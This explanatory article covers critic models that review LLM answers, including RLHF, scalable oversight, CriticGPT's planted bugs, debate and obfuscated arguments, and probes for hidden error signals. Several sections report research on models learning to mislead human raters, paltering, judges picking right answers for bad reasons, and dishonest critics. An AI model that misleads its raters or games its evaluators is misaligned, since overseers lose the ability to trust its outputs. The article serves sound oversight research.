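# Training critic models to evaluate the outputs of large language models

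## What a critic model is and why one is trained

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and another model's finished answer as input and writes a critique, which is a description of what is wrong with the answer. Developers train critics because the usual way of turning a language model into an assistant depends on people judging its answers correctly, and that gets harder as the answers get longer and more technical.

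### Learning from human ratings

A model that has only learned to predict the next word can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a rater, usually a paid worker, marks which is best. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on these judgements. It gives any answer a number that predicts how a rater would score it. Finally, the developers adjust the original model in many small steps so that its answers get higher numbers. They use a reward model because training needs far more judgements than people could supply.

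The method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. They used comparisons because people found them easier than giving absolute scores. The method was attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate.

Human raters sometimes cannot tell whether an answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three things that RLHF tends to conflate: whether an answer is correct, what a rater with limited time thinks of it, and what the reward model predicts. Training raises the reward model's prediction, but correctness rises with it only to the extent that the raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*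 (2022) points out that nobody reliably catches all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain the kinds of errors that raters miss.

Researchers disagree about how badly this goes in practice. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge answers about a long story. After RLHF the model was hardly more accurate, yet in one version of the experiment the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports serious bugs in the code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model was not given the story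 at all. When they fixed these bugs and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they re-ran only one of the settings, without human raters, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence for that incentive. It found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80%, and that on a test with a marketplace scenario it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading by means of true statements) more frequent.

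The case for critics does not depend on the disputed result, because raters cannot mark down errors they miss, whether or not the model has learned to exploit this.

Researchers have called the wider problem *scalable oversight* since 2016. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* as the problem of giving models effective feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Trębacz describes it in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* as making sure that people's ability to check code grows as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Training a critic is one of the more direct attempts to solve this problem.

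### A worked example

Suppose a user in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres asks whether to change the time for boiling eggs. The answering model, which is the model whose output is up for judgement, produces this:

> What a great question, and there are certainly many things one could consider here! At 3,000 metres water boils at about 80 °C. Because it boils sooner, the eggs will be done sooner too, so take two minutes off your usual time.

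Water boils at roughly 90 °C at that height, so the figure is a factual error. Inferring that the egg will be done sooner because the water boils sooner is a reasoning flaw, and would be even if the figure were right, because cooler water cooks an egg more slowly and the user needs more time. The opening sentence is padding, which is a fault of style.

A critic receives the question and this finished answer, meaning the final text that the user gets. It does not normally receive the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that many current models write first. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe a format in which a critique consists of several comments, each attached to a quotation from the answer. In that format, a critique of the egg answer might run:

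- On "about 80 °C": At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C.
- On "the eggs will be done sooner too": This is backwards. Water at a lower temperature cooks eggs more slowly, so the user should add time.
- On "80 °C": The answer should also give the temperature in Fahrenheit.
- On "take two minutes off": Egg white does not set below 100 °C, so the answer should have warned that boiling will not work.

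A developer wants a critic to make comments like those on the boiling point and the cooking time. Each points to a passage, explains the fault and gives the information needed to fix it. The remark about Fahrenheit is a *nitpick*, true but too minor to matter. The remark about egg white is a *hallucinated flaw*, a problem that does not exist, since egg white sets well below 90 °C.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for reviews of scientific papers. It calls a criticism sound if its premises are correct, which rules out hallucinated flaws, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim of the paper, which rules out nitpicks. Of the 23,000 criticisms of conference submissions it collected, 45% were unsound, 28% were sound but minor, and 27% were both sound and substantive. A language model assigned these labels, agreeing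 with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the criticisms, so the unsound and minor ones did not all come from machines.

### Recall and precision

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the evaluator finds. The critique above catches the wrong temperature and the wrong inference but misses the padding, so its recall is 2/3.

*Precision* is the share of the reported flaws that are real, and its value here depends on whether nitpicks count. Three of the four comments are true, so precision is 3/4 if they do. Ryu and colleagues count only criticisms that are both sound and substantive, which would give 2/4. Anyone comparing precision figures from different studies has to check which rule each study uses. Many studies also combine precision and recall into a single score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is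 low whenever either is low. Under the stricter rule, the egg critique has an F1 of 0.57.

It is easy to raise a critic's precision or recall by letting the other fall. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. When Ryu and colleagues stopped rewarding their critic for covering known flaws and rewarded only precision, its precision rose from 47.4% to 65.0% and its recall fell from 51.4% to 10.3%.

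Recall is also hard to measure because it requires a full list of the flaws. The egg answer has such a list because its flaws are *planted errors*, meaning somebody put them there on purpose and knows where they are. A *natural error* is one that the answering model made by itself. A list of natural errors contains only those somebody has already noticed, so a critic gets no credit for finding a new one. Ryu and colleagues therefore describe their recall as coverage of known concerns. Planted errors avoid this problem but may not resemble the mistakes models really make. In the code that McAleese and colleagues studied, the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural ones. This is partly a selection effect, because the natural bugs in their set were ones a rater had already caught.

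### Relatives of the critic

Several other kinds of model also evaluate answers, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

| Model | Typical input | Output for the egg answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | question and answer | a number, say 2.1 |
| Judge | question and one answer, or two to compare | "flawed", or "the other one is better" |
| Critic | question and answer | written comments on particular passages |
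| Self-correcting model | question and its own answer | a new answer with a longer cooking time |

A numerical score is enough to rank answers, but Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that it doesn't show which aspect of an answer failed or what change would help.

A verdict can also be right for bad reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, work with generative reward models, which write a critique and then pick the better of two answers. With only two options, an unreliable critique will often end in the right pick, and training that rewards only the pick reinforces the unreliable critique too. Scientific peer review has the same problem. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, note that two reviews can reach the same recommendation but identify entirely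 different problems. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard for judging a critic. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. A test of a critic therefore has to look at its individual comments.

McAleese and colleagues distinguish self-correction, which uses extra computation to get a better final answer, from scalable oversight, which is meant to help a human judge assess the answer better. One model can perform several such tasks. Saunders and colleagues, for example, trained a single model to answer questions, predict whether an answer contained flaws, write critiques, assess whether a critique was valid, and revise the answer.

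### What a critique is for

The original use of a critic model is to help a human rater. A rater who doesn't know the temperature at which water boils at 3,000 metres may well accept the egg answer, but once a comment points to the figure, the rater can look it up in a minute. The main risk is that raters will rely too much on comments that are wrong. The same rater might also believe the mistaken comment about egg white and tell the user to give up on boiling.

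Critiques can also provide a training signal without a rater. In Kim, Khalifa and colleagues' scheme, the answering model revises its answer using a critique. If an automatic comparison ranks the revision higher, the two versions become a training pair that steers the model towards the better one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) applies the idea to a critic weaker than the model it criticises. Many of this critic's critiques will be misleading, so the method keeps only those that pass a check for relevance and usefulness and after which the stronger model reaches a correct answer. The stronger model then trains on the remaining critiques.

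These uses call for different critics. In a blog post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that an automatic check during training may be over-sensitive, because catching as many errors as possible matters more there than avoiding false alarms. A reviewer that developers consult at work has the opposite priorities, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment to its reader as

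P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The Fahrenheit comment is certainly correct, but it saves nothing and takes time to read, so its value is negative. The value of a complaint about the padded opening depends on the reader, as is often true of complaints about style.

### From proposals to general models

Two papers from 2018 developed the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, because some tasks may be too complicated for a human to judge directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gave the example of using reward modeling to train a model to write novels. A user cannot read a whole novel for every rating, so assistant models would summarise the plot, check the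 grammar and assess the flow of the prose. People would train those assistants the same way, on their simpler tasks. Researchers are still testing debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but its benefit for weaker AI judges remained doubtful.

A critic is simpler than either proposal because one model comments once. OpenAI trained the first critics in 2022 to critique summaries, and in 2024 it trained CriticGPT to critique code.

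General models have since become capable critics without special training. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate each of 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for correctness, significance and evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three combined, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, and the shorter lists probably inflated the AI reviewers' precision.

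Ryu and colleagues found a less favourable balance, again on papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 73.8% and a precision of 29.3%. Their own critic, a small four-billion-parameter model trained for the task, had a recall of 51.4% and a precision of 47.4%. When a different model did the grading, Claude Opus 5's recall dropped to 54.2%, close to the small critic's, and its precision stayed far behind. The small critic's lead in precision therefore held up better than Claude Opus 5's lead in recall.

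## Theory: why finding a flaw may be easier than avoiding it

Critics often review answers from models as capable as they are, and sometimes from the same model. A critic may still find mistakes that it would have made itself, and the usual explanation is that checking an answer takes less ability than producing it.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) explains the P versus NP problem with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be slow but checking a full one takes seconds. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody had published a proof by the end of November 2026. Anthropic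 and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP, which, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), had counted as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one for reasons that have little to do with computation or P versus NP. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes a factual gap, familiar from psychology, in which picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. Similarly, a model that writes that water boils at 80 °C at 3,000 metres may still choose 90 °C when shown both figures.

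### The analogy with complexity theory

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues treat the human rater as a computer that can only do quick checks and the model as one with unlimited computing power. They then ask which problems the rater could reliably train the model to solve.

| Source of the training signal | What people must be able to do | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated answers | solve the problem | P |
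| Rated answers | check an answer | NP and co-NP |
| Answers rated with a critic's help | recognise a valid critique | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| The same, with critiques of critiques | recognise a valid critique of a critique | third level |

Co-NP is the mirror image of NP, where a quick check can confirm a "no". The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of ever larger classes built on top of these. Its second level fits critics neatly, because a typical problem there has the form

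there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the rater rejects C.

Suppose a model gives a delivery route through thirty towns and claims it is the shortest possible. A rater cannot tell whether the claim is true by looking at the route, but if a critic produces a shorter one, the rater only has to add up the distances to see that the claim is false. The critic could therefore make the rater's job easy, which is a stronger argument for critics than the idea that the critic's own job is easy. The example doesn't support that idea, because finding a shorter route may be as hard as the original problem.

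Real critics don't have the unlimited computing power assumed here. OpenAI has since measured how a code reviewer's recall depends on the amount of computation it gets.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument holds fully for 3-SAT, one of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used. The model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. With nine variables, there are 512 combinations. If the model gets it wrong, a critique only needs to name one broken condition, such as "not g, or f, or a" when g is true and f and a are false. Anyone can confirm this by looking up three values, so the judge can be much weaker than the model.

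Flaws in ordinary answers are harder to show. If a summary omits an important event, the critic has no sentence in the summary to quote, but it can point to the passage in the source. Most of the critiques that the 2022 model wrote were about missing content. If a long report misleads through its emphasis while every sentence is defensible, the critic can't point to any passage that shows the flaw.

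Some flaws have no short explanation. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog, and a model's judgement may likewise depend on many weak statistical cues. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach does not address problems a model cannot put into words, and that such problems may be a core difficulty of alignment.

A critique can also be as hard to judge as the answer. For example, a proposal on climate change raises complex economic questions, which depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. On matters of taste, there may be no answer that every rater would consider flawless.

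### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Suppose somebody claims that a 600-digit number is prime and offers a two-step proof that it has no divisor between 2 and X, and none between X and the number's square root. If the number is not prime, a fast test will reveal that, so a critic can be certain that at least one step is false. To identify a false step, the critic would need to know which range contains a divisor. Repeating this for ever smaller ranges would factor the number, which no publicly known method can do at this size unless the number has some special weakness.

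Here the critic could report the result of the fast test, but often it will have only a well-founded suspicion that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can claim the same about a sound argument. Spot checks don't help much, because a rater who examines ten steps of a thousand-step argument with a single flaw has a 1% chance of finding it.

Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that they arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so they are more than a theoretical worry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists them as the main way debate could fail to produce the right answer.

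Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a partial remedy that changes who has to find the flaw. A *prover* splits its claim into smaller claims. An *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true, without having to say what is wrong with it. The prover must then pick a probability and show that it is too high or too low. If a flaw is hidden so well that even the prover can't find it, the prover can't reliably show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, and it loses on average. In code review, the estimator would doubt the parts likely to contain bugs, and the programmer would have to supply tests.

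They prove that an honest estimator can win in this way with computation comparable to the prover's. However, the method rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong; three of the authors found and fixed the error. The result concerns idealised players and does not establish how many of the arguments that matter in practice have a stable form. It suggests that critics should be able to report doubt about a passage when they cannot name the fault.

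### Comparing answering, judging and criticising

How far a model falls short of explaining the flaws it can detect is something one can measure. Saunders and colleagues compare three abilities, G, D and C, by using each to choose among N answers that the model has written to the same question:

- **G** (generator) is the average quality of the model's answers, with no selection.
- **D** (discriminator) is the quality of the answer that the model itself considers least likely to contain flaws.
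- **C** (critique) is the quality of the answer that survives criticism best. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how valid and severe it is, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

All three are now measures of answer quality, so one can subtract them:

GD gap = D − G, GC gap = C − G, CD gap = D − C.

One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats one drawn at random from the same set of N answers. G is then 50%, and the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for the two answers used in the main experiments. The ceiling is below 100% because the random draw sometimes picks the chosen answer itself, and this tie counts as half a win. With hypothetical values of 62% for D and 56% for C, the GD gap would be 12 points and the GC and CD gaps 6 points each. The positive GC gap would mean that critiques help people pick better answers than the model gives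 by default. The positive CD gap would mean that the model can tell good answers from bad in cases where its critiques fail to show a person the difference.

A discriminator can score well across different questions merely by recognising the hard ones. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem.

The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the most realistic task, it stayed roughly constant across model sizes. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk with size, but on reading comprehension it moved the other way. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also became better at telling good answers from bad, and there was no clear sign that their critique ability was catching up.

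A CD gap in either direction can be misleading. C can beat D on easy tasks partly because a person throws out invalid critiques. D may use clues that are not flaws. On summaries, for example, it might recognise the style of a writer it has learned makes more mistakes. Part of the gap may also come from showing people only one critique per answer. When they saw eight, C improved, though it still seemed to fall short of D. All these figures come from 2022 models trained only to imitate human examples, so they do not show how large the gap is in current critics.

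The CD gap matters for safety because RLHF reinforces the answers that raters approve. If a model detects a flaw but its critique does not convey it, the rater approves the flawed answer, even though the model had the information needed to correct the rater. Training on the discriminator's verdicts would remove the need for critiques, but a discriminator learns from human labels, so it learns to miss the types of flaw that raters miss. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. Raters would label all the affected code safe, whereas a critic might describe the hole and a programmer could then confirm it.

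### Error signals that do not reach the text

More recently, researchers have looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express in its output. They mostly use *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes or generates text. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover both the result the model was going to give and the correct one, and so could detect when the two differed.

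Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. Given one corrupted and one clean chain, their probes ranked the corrupted one as more suspect over 98% of the time in all five model set-ups. The models' stated confidence was uninformative, because it clustered at two values with indistinguishable error rates. But the probes were close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer. A critic would need much more than this signal to tell a rater whether an error matters.

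Much of this hidden knowledge may be readable from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, and ranking them by the probability the model gave to "yes" relative to "no" did so 89% of the time. The model's bias towards "yes" kept this difference from showing in its answers, and correcting the bias raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model thirteen times larger, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than the ranking by probability.

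A general lean towards "yes" does not explain the CD gap, because D uses the model's probabilities rather than its stated yes or no, and uses them only to rank answers. The gap most likely comes from the step from a verdict to an explanation. A better threshold would give a rater a more accurate verdict, but it would not give the rater a reason to believe it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning traces of several open models. In 55 to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected in the trace but still reached the right final answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which counts against the models simply having solved the problem again from scratch.

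The effect was much weaker on the models' natural errors. Models silently recovered in at most about 11% of the traces that went wrong, far below the figure for planted errors, perhaps partly because models make natural errors on questions they find hard. The paper reports 1.9% or less because it counts silent recoveries as a share of all questions, including the great majority where the reasoning was right. The evidence for hidden error signals thus comes mainly from planted mistakes in arithmetic and logic, in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and we can infer little from it about the subtler flaws a critic would need to report.

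### Critiques of critiques

If raters cannot judge a critique, a second critic could criticise it, and a third could criticise the second's critique. The higher levels of the hierarchy correspond to these added rounds of criticism. Meta-verification, in which a model checks critiques during training, applies a similar idea in practice. The hope is that each level is easier to judge than the one below.

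*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. The next participants read two of these critiques along with the original answers, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% with critiques, 91% with critiques of critiques and 94% at the level after that. Confidence also rose, and the time per question generally held steady or fell.

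But each level also builds on more work, so a fair comparison holds total effort constant. A majority vote among several ordinary critiques, with the same total effort as one critique of critiques, reached 87% in mathematics. Across the five subjects, the critique of critiques added between zero and four percentage points over such a vote, or fewer than three questions out of 64.

The results were weaker when people judged AI output that was beyond most of them. Reading two AI answers or critiques helped. On mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone and 69% after reading two answers from the larger of two models. But going from the second level of critique to the third lowered their accuracy in three of four settings. When AI models did all the judging, extra levels mostly brought little or no gain. One 14-billion-parameter model ended up with the right answer 98% of the time when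 given two correct answers, but only 1% of the time when given two wrong ones. It was largely repeating what it had read, so adding more critics of that kind would only pass the same mistake to the next level.

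## Training on human-written critiques and human ratings

The first critics learned by imitating critiques that people wrote or from people's ratings of the critics' own critiques. Both methods depend on people recognising flaws, which is the ability critics are supposed to supplement. Researchers have dealt with this mainly by giving graders a known flaw to check each critique against. For CriticGPT in 2024, the flaw was a bug a contractor had just inserted, and in several methods from 2026, it is a point taken from a human critique.

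### Imitating labellers' critiques

Saunders and colleagues tested their 2022 critic mainly on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Hourly contractors paid by OpenAI wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles.

One model learned all the tasks in the table. The example is a story about a quiet king. The reader learns only from the story's last words that he is a character in the video game Minecraft.

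| Task | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Say whether the answer has flaws | Yes | 31,279 |
| Criticise the answer | It should mention that this is a video game | 15,277 |
| Judge whether a critique is valid and helpful | Yes | 41,724 |
| Revise the answer | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft | 14,323 |

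These counts cover topic-based summaries only. The model also trained on an even larger number of examples from question-answering and general summarising tasks.

Most of the tasks need a model's output, so the team collected the data in rounds. Labellers first wrote questions and answers, and a model trained on these produced its own answers. In the second round, labellers rated those answers from 1 to 7, criticised them and revised them. Any rating below 7 required at least one critique, so an answer without a critique counted as having no flaws. In the third round, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labellers marked the helpful ones.

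Each critique had to make one specific point, so labellers could not write that an answer "could be better". They graded each flaw on a four-step scale from minor to critical, with each step meant to be about twice as severe as the one before.

Training used plain supervised learning, which adjusts the model to make the human-written text more probable. A single model was trained on everything because a critic that is also the answering model should have access to any knowledge that model has about its own mistakes.

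In the training text, the word "Yes" (there is a flaw) came directly before every critique. The researchers could therefore supply the "Yes" themselves and make the model criticise any answer, including a perfect one. That makes a filter necessary, and the fourth task in the table provides it. The model's *helpfulness score* for a critique is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two possible verdicts on whether the critique is helpful. The team could sample several critiques, rank them by this score and show a person the best ones first.

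When the model revised its own summaries, revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only if the critique was the highest-scoring of several. Even then, the gain may not have justified the computation. Writing several revisions without a critique and picking the best appeared to work even better, although the results were noisy.

People found the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general assistant built from the same pre-trained model, but clearly less often than critiques by other people. Imitation teaches a model to write what a labeller would have written, so it gives no reward for noticing something the labeller missed, and more data of the same kind would not change this. In the third round, labellers had also ranked the helpful critiques from best to worst. The team did not use these rankings, but two years later such rankings became the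 main training signal.

### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF. They used much the same method as OpenAI used for ChatGPT, except that people ranked critiques instead of ordinary answers. The questions and answers came almost entirely from OpenAI's RLHF data, and the team kept only pairs in which at least half the answer's lines were Python code.

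The researchers saw several problems with the obvious way to collect rankings, which is to sample a few critiques of an ordinary answer and ask which is best. Many answers contain no serious flaw for a critique to find. When there is one, the person ranking the critiques may not know about it and so cannot tell that a critique has missed it. Checking an obscure claim about a programming library may take a long time. People who cannot judge the substance also tend to be swayed by style.

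They therefore added a step that they call *tampering*:

1. A contractor edits a model-written program to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if he or she had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consists of the contractor's own description of the bug.
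4. A reward model learns to predict which critiques contractors rank higher overall.
5. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) makes high-scoring critiques more probable. PPO limits how far the critic can move in one step, which keeps the training stable.

The check in step 2 was lenient. A critic that finds a bug with probability p misses it at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³, so a bug that the critic finds 80% of the time would still pass about half the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly either, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. A lenient rule also has an advantage, because the reward model learns most from a ranking when some critiques catch the bug and others miss it. The team replaced the critic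 used in the check twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many to get past an early CriticGPT.

The paper gives an example of a subtle bug that ChatGPT made itself, rather than one a person inserted. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-private". CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer comparison. In the same critique, it complained that the program opened files only for reading, which is hardly a fault because the task didn't ask for anything else.

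Contractors rated every critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others. Independent re-rating showed that they tended to overrate their own gold critiques, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

### What the planted bugs contributed

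A contractor who has just planted a bug knows at least one problem that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, and less on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques for overall quality, they often disagreed if the program was a low-rated answer from ordinary ChatGPT data. They agreed considerably more often if the program contained a planted bug and they could see a description of it. The planted bugs were also more severe, which may explain some of this difference.

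The team then trained critics only on rankings for unmodified code. These critics were much worse at finding both natural and planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model. The smaller dataset may also explain part of the drop, since tampered programs made up the large majority of the training data. GPT-4 graded this comparison because the gap was so large that the team saw no need for human ratings.

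Planting bugs could have taught critics to spot edited code instead of faulty code if the edits had left recognisable traces. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from good ones. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. Larger ones did better, but in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The critiques sometimes contained what a bare verdict had missed, whereas on the 2022 summaries, models could detect more than their critiques conveyed.

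The method also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, in the hope that these would look more like models' real mistakes.

After this training, CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it.

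### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's critiques more cautious. They contained fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT's, but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. This may be partly because CriticGPT was trained with less compute. It had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained at a similar scale.

The team used *Force Sampling Beam Search*, a search procedure that runs when the critic is in use, to get longer critiques without too many false claims. The procedure relies on the critiques' format, in which every comment follows a highlighted quotation from the answer.

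The procedure begins by writing the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to select a passage and comment on it. The critic completes this opening in four different ways. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the two best go on to the next round. There, the procedure removes the end of each critique and adds a new quotation marker, so that the critic has to find something else to say. It again writes four continuations of each. After four rounds, there are

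4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

critiques: four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. From all 28, including the short early ones, the procedure selects the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Take the egg answer, which has a wrong boiling point, a wrong conclusion about the cooking time and a padded opening. Suppose that the search has produced these three critiques, with invented scores:

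| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point and cooking time | 2 | 1.8 | **2.0** | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus the padding | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| The same, plus Fahrenheit and egg white | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | **3.3** |

The modifier is the drop in reward-model score that the developer will accept for one more highlighted passage. In this example, with a modifier of 0.1, the user gets the two most important corrections. At 0.3, the critique also includes the remark about padding. At 0.5, the user gets the longest critique, even though it contains a nitpick and a hallucinated flaw. The choice changes at 0.2 and 0.4.

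The modifier affects only the final selection, so a developer can get shorter or longer critiques without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. The version they usually call CriticGPT averages four highlights.

Forced quotations would make critiques worse without a good reward model. Once the critic has mentioned every real flaw, a new quotation marker makes it comment on something sound, and only the reward model's score can keep that comment out of the final critique. The critic's training also matters. When ChatGPT wrote the critiques and the same reward model selected them, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

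The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training an answering model. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of assisted human ratings for each setting and train a model on each, which was too expensive.

### Using human critiques to check a model's reasons

Human critiques take a long time to produce. In the CriticGPT study, experienced programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. Several recent methods are therefore designed to get more training out of existing critiques. Most of them train judges that compare two answers, write a critique and then name the better answer. Developers of these judges must decide how to reward a good critique, as must developers of critics that review a single answer.

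The usual reward depends only on whether the judge picks the right answer, and a judge can do that for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two answers because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but it had not checked the length. Its reasons were that the answer had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options clearly. The larger model o3 made the same choice and gave three of the experts' four reasons.

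Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way, the share of human reasons it reproduced fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had learned to get the same reward without checking the answers.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for an automatic way to recognise good critiques. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and tested how often language models agreed with their labels. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. Like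 the experience with planted bugs, this small test suggests that grading a critique is much easier with a reference to compare it with.

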